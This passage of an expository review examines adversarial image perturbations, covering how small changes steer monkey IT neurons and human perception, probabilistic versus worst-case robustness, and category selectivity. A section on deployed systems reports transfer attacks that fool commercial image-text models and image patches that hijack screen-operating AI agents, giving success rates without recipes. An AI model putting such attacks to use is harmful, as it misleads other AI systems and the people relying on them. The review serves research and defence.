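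The responses of ten sites to an image form a point in a ten-dimensional space. The researchers chose a direction in this space, such as "raise site 3 and leave the others unchanged" or "raise sites 1, 4 and 7 equally". They looked for a change to each photograph that would move the point as far as possible in that direction and as little as possible in any other. On the first day of each two-day experiment, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs and fitted a model based on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. On the second day, they showed the monkey new photographs and their altered versions, usually about 40 times each.

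The table gives the results for three sites in a group of seven, each targeted separately on the same 50 photographs. Responses are in spikes per second, and shifts are in standard deviations of the site's normal responses.

| Target site | Range, unaltered photographs | Average, altered photographs | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5 |

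At the first two sites, the average altered photograph produced a stronger response than any unaltered one. At the third, the average response to altered photographs was close to the top of the range for unaltered ones. Responses at the other sites in the group typically changed little.

In directions that involved several sites, the typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations, while a site's normal responses span about four. On a single image, the shift in the intended direction was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The ratio rose to 4.9 when the researchers averaged the shifts over all the photographs before measuring the side effects, because the unintended shifts partly cancelled out.

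These ratios make the control look more precise than it was. Gaziv and colleagues divided the total length of the unintended movement by the square root of the number of remaining directions, to compare groups of different sizes. With ten sites there are nine such directions, so the reported side effects are a third of the total length. The experiment moved the neurons strongly in the chosen direction, but without the division, the unintended movement on a single image was about 3.1 standard deviations, slightly longer than the intended one.

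Some directions were much easier to reach than others. The model predicted average shifts of roughly 4 standard deviations in the hardest directions and 10 in the easiest. The recorded shifts were smaller, but their order generally matched the predictions. In three of the four main experiments, the researchers tested the eight directions with the largest predicted shifts and only the two with the smallest, out of 637 candidates. The typical shift of 2.7 is therefore probably higher than it would be for directions picked at random. In preliminary work, raising responses was also easier than lowering them, so the researchers concentrated on increases.

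This unevenness matters for density. In ordinary photograph classifiers, a targeted attack can usually produce any chosen category with a change about twice as long as the shortest one that alters the category. The IT results don't show that a small change can produce any chosen pattern of activity, even among ten sites. IT contains about 10 million neurons, and control over a few sites may not extend to large groups.

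Gaziv and colleagues also used their model to test whether adding one fixed pattern to any photograph could push the neurons in a chosen direction. The model predicted almost no effect, so every photograph needed its own change. The researchers didn't test this prediction on a monkey. Universal patterns can fool ImageNet networks on most photographs, but that is an easier task because any change in the network's answer is enough, while the fixed pattern for neurons had to produce one particular shift with few side effects.

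They tested more natural viewing conditions by cutting eight patches from each of twelve smartphone photographs and showing them in quick succession, as if the monkey's gaze were moving around the scene. The altered patches shifted the neurons' responses by 2.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.2 under the usual laboratory conditions.

How close the altered images were to the originals is less clear. The search limited the predicted side effects on other neurons, but the published objective doesn't penalize the size of the image change. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible on visual inspection. Without a measured distance, the results can't establish density at any particular radius.

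### Reading a category from the whole group

In *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues measured something closer to a category decision than Guo and colleagues did two years later. They recorded from face-selective areas of IT in three monkeys and trained a simple classifier, called a decoder, to tell from the neural responses whether the monkey was looking at a human face or a monkey face. For the first monkey, the decoder correctly classified 97.4 per cent of unaltered human faces.

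They then altered 40 human faces so that a model of 22 neurons in the first monkey predicted the response pattern typical of monkey faces. At the largest change, the decoder labelled 32 per cent of the altered faces as monkey faces. The same images had success rates of 35 and 38 per cent in the other two monkeys, although the model contained no data from them.

In the first monkey, changes of the same size made by other methods did much worse:

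- Gaussian noise succeeded on 3 per cent of faces.
- Blending in a real monkey face succeeded on 7 per cent.
- An attack on an artificial network, without any neural data, never succeeded.

The altered faces moved the neural responses from one kind of face towards another, rather than merely confusing the decoder as damaged pictures might. When Yuan and colleagues trained a second decoder to separate faces from other objects, it still classified 98 per cent of the altered images as faces.

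A harder version of the attack altered pictures of objects to make neurons respond as they do to human faces. It succeeded on 20 per cent of images in one monkey and 22 per cent in another, while the decoder mistook fewer than 1 per cent of unaltered objects for faces. Some of the altered human faces also misled monkeys and people who had to categorise them.

These changes were larger than those Guo and colleagues used to reverse a site's preference. Yuan and colleagues report mean squared changes of 55 to 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 7 to 10 brightness steps per pixel value. At 224 by 224 pixels, the L2 length is 11 to 15. Guo and colleagues put the range at 21.4 to 43, which is hard to reconcile with the original figures, because the largest change should be only 1.35 times as long as the smallest, not twice as long. On either estimate, the changes were several times longer than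 4.0. They were still only a fifth of the distance between the two closest unaltered faces in the comparison set.

At this distance, most human faces still produced a human-face response, so the attack didn't show that errors are dense for the decoder, though a stronger attack might have. The model had data from only 22 neurons, and each image had to change a whole pattern of responses, which is harder than raising one site's response as far as possible.

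### Why the choice of model matters

All these attacks depend on a model that predicts how neurons respond to new images. Researchers usually test such a model by how well it predicts responses to new photographs. This is a weak test of whether the model can guide an attack, because photographs are far apart in image space and an attack depends on responses to images close to one of them.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, used 14 ordinary networks and several robust ones to predict activity in human brain scans, in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The ordinary networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. But a change to an image with an L2 norm of 5 could push a model's prediction for the face area far outside its normal range, while a shuffled version of the same change had little effect.

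A change designed for one ordinary model hardly affected the others, so for the same altered photograph, one model would predict a dramatic response from a brain area and another almost none. Both predictions can't be right, so much of this sensitivity must come from the models, not the brain. Changes designed on robust models carried over better, and large ones looked meaningful. Those for the face area made parts of the picture look more like a face or less like one. McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't show the altered images to people in a scanner, so these results are evidence only about the models.

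Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the test on neurons in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They recorded from face-selective areas of IT in two macaques and fitted two models to each recording site, one based on an ordinary ResNet-50 and one on an adversarially trained version. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

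The researchers then used each model to turn each of ten photographs into a graded series of eleven images. The model predicted that the site's response would rise in steps along each series, from below its normal level for the photograph to above it. If the model was right, the recorded responses should have followed the same steps. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and recorded responses at five sites in each monkey.

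| Model | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

The robust model gave much better control in both animals. Its images emphasised the outlines of faces, while those from the ordinary model relied more on textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

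Five sites per monkey and two versions of one network are little evidence for a general rule, but a larger experiment had similar results. In a conference abstract (*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*), Wang (2025) reports recordings from IT and two earlier visual areas in five macaques, with models based on ten networks. Adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers controlled the neurons most reliably, although most of the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

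These results make the earlier attacks harder to compare, because the attacks used different networks. Guo and colleagues used an adversarially trained network, after finding that it transferred to IT better than the alternatives they screened. Yuan and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-101. That choice, rather than the robustness of the neurons, may explain some of the extra distance their images needed and some of their failures.

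## Whether small changes can also switch what people see

Small changes to a photograph can reverse the category preference of neural sites in IT cortex, yet faint noise rarely seems to make anyone mistake a dog for a bird. Guo and colleagues tested how visible their changes were to 50 people online. In each trial, people saw two images for 100 milliseconds each, with a short gap between them, and judged whether the two were identical. For changes with an L2 length of 1, they were right 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were right 97.4 per cent of the time when the images were two different photographs, so they were paying attention.

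In a pilot test by McNeal and Ratan Murty, changes of length 5 were too faint for people to notice. The average IT site reversed its preference at a length of 4.0, so a change that people may not notice can reverse a site's preference. To explain this apparent paradox, Guo and colleagues suggest that either vision is less robust than it seems or the brain corrects the errors of individual neurons.

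Choosing between these explanations requires image changes designed to alter perception itself. As with neurons, researchers design the changes on artificial neural networks and test whether they have the same effect on people.

### Faint biases from ordinary networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed each change to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, because such changes are more likely to fool another network too. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, which is clearly visible on a screen. The 38 participants saw each image for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short their processing of it. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

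As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same change upside down before adding it to the photograph. Participants made more errors with the adversarial version than with the control, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to a later analysis. The change might have hidden useful details, so they also used photographs that belonged to neither category. For example, they altered a picture of an aeroplane to make the networks classify it as a dog, and participants had to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the targeted category more than half the time in all three pairs of categories.

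With unlimited time, people generally still named the original object. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5 per cent for adversarial images and 8.9 per cent for the controls. They took this as a sign that hidden details might explain part of the 2018 effect.

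Their main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given category. In one experiment, the researchers took a photograph of something else, such as an omelette, and pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. The choices depended on the question, so participants weren't just picking the cleaner image.

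In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the version that the networks favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance, on average. In the cat-and-truck experiment, they chose it 52 per cent of the time when the changes were only two brightness steps. A network that the researchers had not used to design the changes chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

Changing every value in these images by two steps produces a change with an L2 length of at most 3.5, close to the 4.0 that reversed the preference of an average IT site. Changes of this size therefore have some effect on human perception, but it amounts to two extra choices in a hundred. When participants had to classify a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

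The type of network had some effect on people's choices. In a direct comparison at 16 steps, people chose images designed on transformers over those designed on convolutional networks about 61 per cent of the time. The transformers' changes tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people's choices correlated weakly with the strength of those edges.

A forced choice can make such effects look more meaningful than they are. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed an experiment in which people matched labels to meaningless-looking patterns that a network classifies confidently. About 90 per cent of participants had agreed with the network more often than chance, but the average participant agreed on only 10 per cent of the images, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance.

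Dujmović and colleagues then gave people four labels for each of ten such patterns. Agreement was 49.8 per cent when the wrong labels were random, but 28.5 per cent when they shared some obvious feature with the pattern, such as an orange curve. Chance was 25 per cent. Those patterns were not small changes to photographs, but with altered photographs too, a hint of colour or texture can lead people to choose "cat" over "truck" without seeing a cat.

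### Large shifts from robust networks

Adversarially trained networks produced much stronger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, with no flickering pattern afterwards, then chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The original category was always among the options, so the task didn't force anyone into an error.

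The researchers designed the changes on four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some changes only had to stop the network from choosing the original category, while others had to make it choose one of the other eight. The researchers corrected for random answers by measuring how often each person misidentified a plain blue circle or triangle.

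Changes designed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people at L2 budgets up to 30. When the changes were designed on the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90 per cent of people's answers at a budget of 30 no longer named the original category. When a change was designed to produce a particular category, 60 per cent of answers named it, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. Results for the untargeted changes were similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on a very short glimpse.

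People were still harder to redirect than networks. The change typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second, separately trained robust network.

The targeted changes also worked on other starting images. Participants picked the target category 51 per cent of the time for photographs of the same nine categories from a different source, 55 per cent for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70 per cent for random noise. The noise result is the least convincing, because the altered noise often looked little like the intended animal. Participants had no "none of these" option, so a faint resemblance could have been enough for them to pick the target, as Dujmović and colleagues would expect.

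The same kind of change can also make an image easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (2024) strengthened the correct category in pictures this way to help people learn to tell categories apart. The paper does not settle whether the changes bring out features already in the picture or add new ones.

### Whether a change of 30 is small

An L2 change of 30, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, alters each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. This L2 change is more than 300 times the median distance from a photograph to the nearest boundary of an ordinary ResNet-50. Gaziv and colleagues say on a demonstration page that attack studies typically use budgets of 3 or less.

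*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the supplement to the published version of the study, gives two reasons for calling a change of length 30 small. Random changes only begin to impair human recognition at about that length, and two natural photographs are typically about 132 apart.

The comparison with random changes is weak, because tolerance of random noise is no evidence that people would also tolerate a well-chosen change of the same length. Suppose that random changes of length 30 made people misidentify 1 per cent of images, and that the same noisy images always caused the errors. By the calculation that Ford and colleagues applied to networks, at least half of all the noisy images would lie within 0.18 of one that people get wrong. The calculation doesn't establish this for real people, because their errors are partly random slips.

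The same laboratory had raised a more serious objection a year earlier. Guo and colleagues, including Lee and DiCarlo, wrote that fooling people with an L2 budget above 20 is "trivially feasible", because one can paste in an object from the target category. They cited *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22.

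The table lists these lengths on one scale. The two CIFAR-10 distances are the values after enlarging the images to 224 by 224 pixels, which multiplies every L2 distance by seven.

| Change or distance | L2 length |
|---|---|
| Change people could not detect (Guo and colleagues) | 1 |
| Reversal of an average IT site's preference (Guo and colleagues) | 4.0 |
| Largest change within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 | 12 |
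| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple (Tramèr and colleagues) | 19 |
| Closest CIFAR-10 photographs from different categories | 25 |
| Largest budget in the main human results (Gaziv and colleagues) | 30 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 |

Gaziv and colleagues compared their method with a simple alternative, blending each photograph with one from the target category. At budgets up to 30, blending left people's answers at baseline. They estimated that blending would need a budget of 47 to bring the target category to 10 per cent of answers, while 9 was enough with the best robust network.

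The effect of a change of size 30, however, depends on whether it blends in a second picture or pastes in part of one. When two photographs are 130 apart, moving 30 from one towards the other mixes in the second at 23 per cent strength, which leaves only a faint ghost of it. Pasting concentrates the same change in a small area at full strength. If the pasted patch differs from what it covers by as much as two typical photographs differ, a change of 30 can replace about 5 per cent of the picture, or a square of 52 by 52 pixels, which is larger than a whole CIFAR-10 image. The patch could replace a small bird, but it would leave most of a large dog visible.

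The blending test therefore shows that the robust network's changes were well chosen, but it doesn't answer the objection for photographs of small objects, where a budget of 30 is large enough to swap one object for another.

### Whether people are making a mistake

If someone pastes a pineapple into a picture, people who then see a pineapple are not mistaken. Human judgement decides whether a network's answer is wrong, but people have no such outside standard for their own answers. Elsayed and colleagues used the answers of people with unlimited time as the standard for people in a hurry. By that standard, the changes in the 2018 experiment caused real mistakes, because people could still clearly see the original object when they looked for longer.

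It is harder to say that the changes from robust networks cause mistakes. The untargeted changes worked about as well at 800 milliseconds as at 100, and many of the altered pictures contain visible features of another animal. These results show that human category boundaries lie within a distance of 30 of many photographs, but not that people misjudge what they see.

A person can change what a simple picture shows without using a network. In the digit experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, one of the researchers used an image editor to alter 50 handwritten digits by hand, with an L-infinity limit of 0.4. For 88 per cent of these, at least 70 per cent of the people who judged them agreed on a new digit, compared with 37 per cent for an automated method. At a limit of 0.3, the figures fell to 26 per cent by hand and 21 per cent for the automated method. One classifier was guaranteed to keep the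 correct answer on 87 per cent of test digits for any change up to 0.4, but its answers matched people's on only 12 per cent of the digits altered by hand at that limit, because it kept its original answer when the digit had changed.

Bartoldson and colleagues had the same labellers judge attacked CIFAR-10 images and the unaltered originals. Accuracy was on average 25 per cent lower on the attacked versions, and at least 21 per cent lower for every labeller, including GPT-4. The comparison used only images on which an attack had already fooled a very robust network, so the drop across all images would be much smaller.

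Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a less formal test on a lecture audience. Most people saw an altered house as a road and an altered sea as a mountain, and so did a classifier that Fort had helped design. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of categories, so the test is more an illustration than a measurement.

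### How many photographs have such a neighbour

Gaziv and colleagues described their changes as "wormholes" that lead from any image to a very different category. But they say they don't know whether every photograph has a nearby image that people would put in another category, or whether small changes can reach every category. They consider the 90 per cent result consistent with such images being abundant, and the 60 per cent result a sign that several categories are usually nearby, but not always all of them.

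Both percentages are averages over answers, whereas density concerns the share of photographs that can be altered successfully. The averages still imply a minimum for that share. Count an altered photograph as a success if more than half of the answers give a category other than the original. Since at most 50 per cent of the answers do so for each failure, an average of 90 per cent requires at least 80 per cent of the photographs to be successes. By the same reasoning, the targeted result implies success for at least 20 per cent of the combinations of photograph and category, although the true share could be much higher.

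At a radius of 30, images that people assign to another category seem to be dense around photographs of these animals. It is much less certain that every chosen category is that close. The true shares could be higher than measured, because the changes came from an imperfect model of human vision.

These results favour the view that perception is less stable than readers of Guo and colleagues might have assumed, but they don't rule out error correction. An average IT site reversed its preference at 4.0, while the chosen category reached only 10 per cent of people's answers at 9. Pooling across many neurons could explain this gap. The gap could also arise because it is easier to design a change that alters one site than one that alters a whole judgement, and because the experiments compared monkeys' neurons with people's answers.

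### Whether robust networks share human boundaries

Robust networks can find changes that alter how people categorise a picture, but there is evidence that they don't draw category boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues designed pictures to split pairs of robust classifiers, and each classifier matched the participants on only about half of them. Indecision among the participants doesn't explain this. Even when all ten people who saw a picture agreed, the classifiers matched them on 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of pictures. When participants said they were certain, the figures were 48.0 to 52.6 per cent.

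Although each pair had to average 50 per cent, a single classifier could have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with realistic disagreement between individuals, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent. With real participants, no classifier scored close to that, although the two convolutional networks weakly matched people once the analysis took confidence into account.

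Among 17 other robust networks, the researchers found no significant link between a network's accuracy under attack and how often it agreed with people. The networks agreed with one another on only 67.2 per cent of the pictures, about as often as they agreed with people.

This undermines the use of a robust network as a map of human categories. People may not share the boundaries that such a network has near a photograph, and they may have others, so the number of categories close to the photograph for the network is a poor estimate of the number close to it for a person. None of this contradicts the finding that certain changes redirect human perception, because Gaziv and colleagues measured that effect directly on people.

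The two studies also looked at different parts of image space. Gaziv and colleagues stayed within a fixed distance of existing images, while Reznik and colleagues used an image generator that could produce pictures far from any photograph, where adversarial training does not constrain a network's answers. Reznik and colleagues also tested only networks trained for ImageNet's usual L-infinity budget of 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues had found that L-infinity-trained networks were significantly worse than L2-trained ones at steering people towards a chosen category, so L2-trained networks might match human boundaries somewhat better.

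## What nearby errors imply for image classifiers and for theories of visual representation

A classifier can be right about almost every photograph it receives even if almost every photograph has a misclassified image close to it. How much these nearby errors matter in practice depends on whether someone or something is searching for them. For theories of vision, they raise the question of what it means to call a cell a "face neuron" if a small change to a picture of a dog can make the cell fire as strongly as a face does.

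### Two error rates for one classifier

A classifier's worst-case reliability depends on whether it misclassifies any image within a given distance of a photograph, while its average-case reliability depends on the proportion of those images it misclassifies. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the subject, calls the average-case property probabilistic robustness.

Suppose a classifier labels 95 of every 100 photographs correctly, and that for each of those 95, one in a trillion possible faint changes causes an error. If a camera adds a random faint change to every picture, the error rate rises from 5 per cent by only about one picture in a trillion. If an attacker finds a harmful change every time, the error rate rises to 100 per cent.

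Real networks are less extreme, but the gap between the effects of adversarial and random changes is still very large. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It classified 94.85 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and AutoAttack cut that to zero. When they changed the pixel values at random by up to 0.03, or about eight brightness steps, an average of 97.64 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct.

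The failures caused by random changes were concentrated in a small share of the images. For 89.82 per cent of the correctly classified images, at most one random change in a hundred caused an error. For about 5 per cent, more than one in ten did. It follows from the published figures that this group accounted for nearly half of the failures, if not more.

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training protected correct answers from random changes better than most methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for the specialised methods. But their measure leaves out images that a network gets wrong before any change. Multiplying this measure by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the approximate percentage of all test images that it gets right under random changes.

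| Training | Unaltered | Random change up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 | 0 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 46.3 |

The adversarially trained network is the only one of the three with any protection against attack, and it performs best under heavy noise. Under faint noise, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary network. Either of the other two would be a better choice when images have little noise and no attacks are expected.

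*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and adversarial training as robust but too conservative. As a compromise, it proposes requiring the network to be right after nearly all small changes instead of every one. In some high-dimensional settings, a classifier that meets this weaker standard can be as accurate on unaltered data as the best possible classifier, while one that meets the strict standard can't. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the average-case measure to medical images, where most disturbances presumably come from the equipment and the patient rather than an attacker.

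### When something searches for the errors

Average-case figures are no longer a good guide when someone selects images for their effect on the classifier, as an adversary does. The adversary doesn't need to see inside the network. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), attackers who only send images to a system and read its answers can succeed, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An adversary can also design the change on a substitute network and rely on it to fool the target as well.

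An optimiser can find the same errors without hostile intent. Suppose an engineer tunes an image generator to raise a classifier's score for "cat". A meaningless pattern that scores as high as a convincing cat is an equally good result by that measure, and it may be easier to reach. This is how the evolutionary algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues used produced static that a classifier labelled with high confidence.

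Even picking the highest-scoring of many random candidates is a weak form of search. Suppose one candidate in a million is an error with a very high score. For the same classifier, a set of 1,000 candidates will contain such an error about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a set of a million will contain one about 63 per cent of the time. If the set contains one, a program that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will pick it.

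### Evidence from deployed systems

Some of the clearest evidence that commercial products make such errors comes from image-text models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. Researchers design a change using open models, then show the altered picture to a commercial one. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), changes of up to 16/255 fooled GPT-4o on 97 per cent of images. They fooled Claude 3.5 on 67 per cent, but made it give the description the attacker wanted on only 26 per cent. This limit is four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the results don't show that the errors are as close as those of ordinary classifiers.

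*DarkLLM* (2026) gives success rates for an earlier targeted method on a wider range of models, including 65 per cent for GPT-4o, 42 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 34 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The figures show that the weakness carries over to commercial products, but they don't measure how common it is in the newest ones, because all these models now have successors. Commercial models are harder targets than open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.4, attributes this to a larger difference between the attacker's substitute model and the real system.

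Open models differ widely in how often targeted attacks succeed against them. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks on one small model, Granite Vision, succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time at the larger budgets, while the rate for another, Phi-3.5 Vision, stayed around 2 per cent at every budget. Phi-3.5 Vision may be robust, or the attack may suit it poorly.

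A wrong answer from a model doesn't always have consequences. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Image patches misled the underlying model in 84.5 per cent of cases but had the intended effect on the computer in only 20.3 per cent.

Attacks can lose even more of their success in physical settings. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands against published methods for hiding traffic signs from cameras. These methods use printed patches that people can easily see, unlike the small changes in most adversarial examples. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, method and car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original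 papers. However, an attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars.

One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars remember a sign from when they detect it until they pass it. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it succeeded 90 per cent of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it would hide the sign on only 12 per cent of approaches. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. With a 10 per cent chance of success at each of the 20 moments, the false sign would register on 88 per cent of approaches.

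Some physical failures don't depend on dense errors. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple repeating patterns, made without adversarial machine learning, can mislead stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views. On one commercial camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of this triggered emergency braking. The weakness comes from how the cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, so a perfectly robust image classifier would not remove it.

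Simulations can also overstate how well a pattern will work. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) describes a test of 31 million patterns against surveillance software, which gave promising results but showed significant gaps between simulation and real use. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) names three obstacles for attackers outside the laboratory: image compression can erase a faint change, a separate program may detect the attack, and people may notice a stronger change.

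Compression is only a partial defence, though. Programs that detect AI-generated pictures are a good test case because people passing off fakes have a reason to attack them. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), light compression made the attacks slightly less effective, but heavier compression made the detectors worse, which outweighed this benefit. The detectors generally still misclassified the altered fakes.

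Real criminals often use cruder methods than optimisation. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple edits such as cropping and blurring, not optimisation. These samples can't show how rare optimised attacks are, because they leave out any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

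### Failures without an attacker

Most images reach a classifier without anyone trying to fool it. Ordinary changes in the data, such as bad weather, motion blur, a new camera or an unfamiliar kind of object, may therefore cause more failures in practice than adversarial examples do. Zhang and colleagues consider average-case robustness arguably more relevant to real applications, because many users only need the risk of error to stay below an acceptable level.

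This argument rests on how often each kind of change occurs, not on a count of failures, and it is weak for any system that people benefit from fooling. Random pixel noise is also a poor substitute for ordinary changes. Fog, for example, alters the whole image in a structured way and can change it much more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, so a classifier that does well under faint noise may still fail in fog.

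Protection against ordinary damage can even come at the cost of protection against attacks. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks while rewarding or penalising category selectivity in their units. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's average activity for the category that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

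Networks with less selective units were more robust to blur, noise and other common kinds of damage. On one set of damaged photographs, accuracy rose by as much as 4 percentage points. But they were easier to fool with gradient attacks, because their outputs changed faster as the image changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading information about categories over many units dilutes the effect of ordinary damage. An attack can avoid this dilution by pushing many units in a harmful direction together.

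### What category selectivity means

For decades, neuroscientists have classified neurons by their selectivity, a practice that Guo and colleagues question. They reversed the preferences of sites in IT cortex by making small changes to photographs, and concluded that a neuron's category selectivity is "not a locally stable functional property". They argue that ideas such as "object detector" and "category selectivity" are not enough to describe accurately how the higher visual areas encode images.

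A defender of selectivity can reply that it was always a claim about natural images. On this view, a neuron prefers faces if it responds more to them, on average, than to other things the animal normally sees, and a specially designed exception doesn't change that average. A classifier that is nearly always right can be defended in the same way, by its average performance. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024), which is about the larger brain areas that respond to categories, calls the evidence for selectivity "robust and reliable", but argues that the idea has given the field too narrow a view of these areas and that their relevance to behaviour would explain their organisation better.

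The defence works if selectivity is meant to describe a neuron's responses, but not if it is meant to explain them. If a neuron fires because it has detected a face, an image without a face should not drive it harder than faces do. The most strongly altered photographs usually did drive sites harder than images from their preferred category, so the sites must respond to some property that usually accompanies that category in natural images but can occur without it.

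Another defence is that the brain represents categories in populations of neurons, so the instability of one neuron matters little. Good evidence shows that populations carry the information. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) analysed recordings from 100 neurons per monkey in IT and V4, an earlier visual area. The two monkeys had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, including faces, cars and tables, and simple linear decoders told the categories apart with 92 to 94 per cent accuracy. The responses were averages over 50 viewings of each image, which removes much of the noise a brain must handle in a single glance.

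Szegedy and colleagues made a similar argument about artificial networks in 2013. Researchers at the time often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. For example, the images for one unit in a digit classifier were digits with a rounded stroke at the bottom. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units, giving each unit in a layer a random weight and finding the images with the largest weighted sum of activity. These images seemed to have as much in common as the ones that activated a single unit, both for digits and for photographs shown to AlexNet. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activity as a whole and not in the individual units.

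The evidence was a visual comparison of a few rows of pictures, so it can't rule out that some units are special. The result is also to be expected if a layer gives similar activity to similar images, because the images at the far end of almost any direction will then tend to resemble one another. The finding still weakens the case for treating a unit as a detector just because the images that activate it most share a theme.

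But a population code isn't necessarily stable. An ordinary classifier also bases its answer on a weighted combination of many units, often thousands, and tiny changes to an image still flip it. Leavitt and Morcos found that the networks that spread category information most widely were the easiest to attack. The population defence therefore needs evidence that the brain's combined signal resists image changes designed to alter it, which decoding unaltered images doesn't provide. When Yuan and colleagues attacked a population decoder directly, they changed its answer for about a third of human faces, though this took larger changes than reversing single sites did.

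### Models of the brain that agree on photographs

Selectivity is also an incomplete test of computer models of the brain, because a model can reproduce a brain area's preferences on photographs and still be wrong about what drives them. McNeal and Ratan Murty built each of their 14 ordinary brain models by fitting a weighted sum of an existing network's internal activity to brain scans, keeping the network's own weights fixed. The scans came from four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times, with 485 photographs used to fit the models and 515 to test them. The models agreed on the test photographs, but faint changes to the images made their predictions swing widely, and in different ways from model to model.

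The fitting procedure makes this less surprising. The internal layers have at least thousands of values, and 485 photographs can't determine a separate weight for each. Many different sets of weights will predict the scans about equally well, but their predictions can differ for changes that never occur between photographs.

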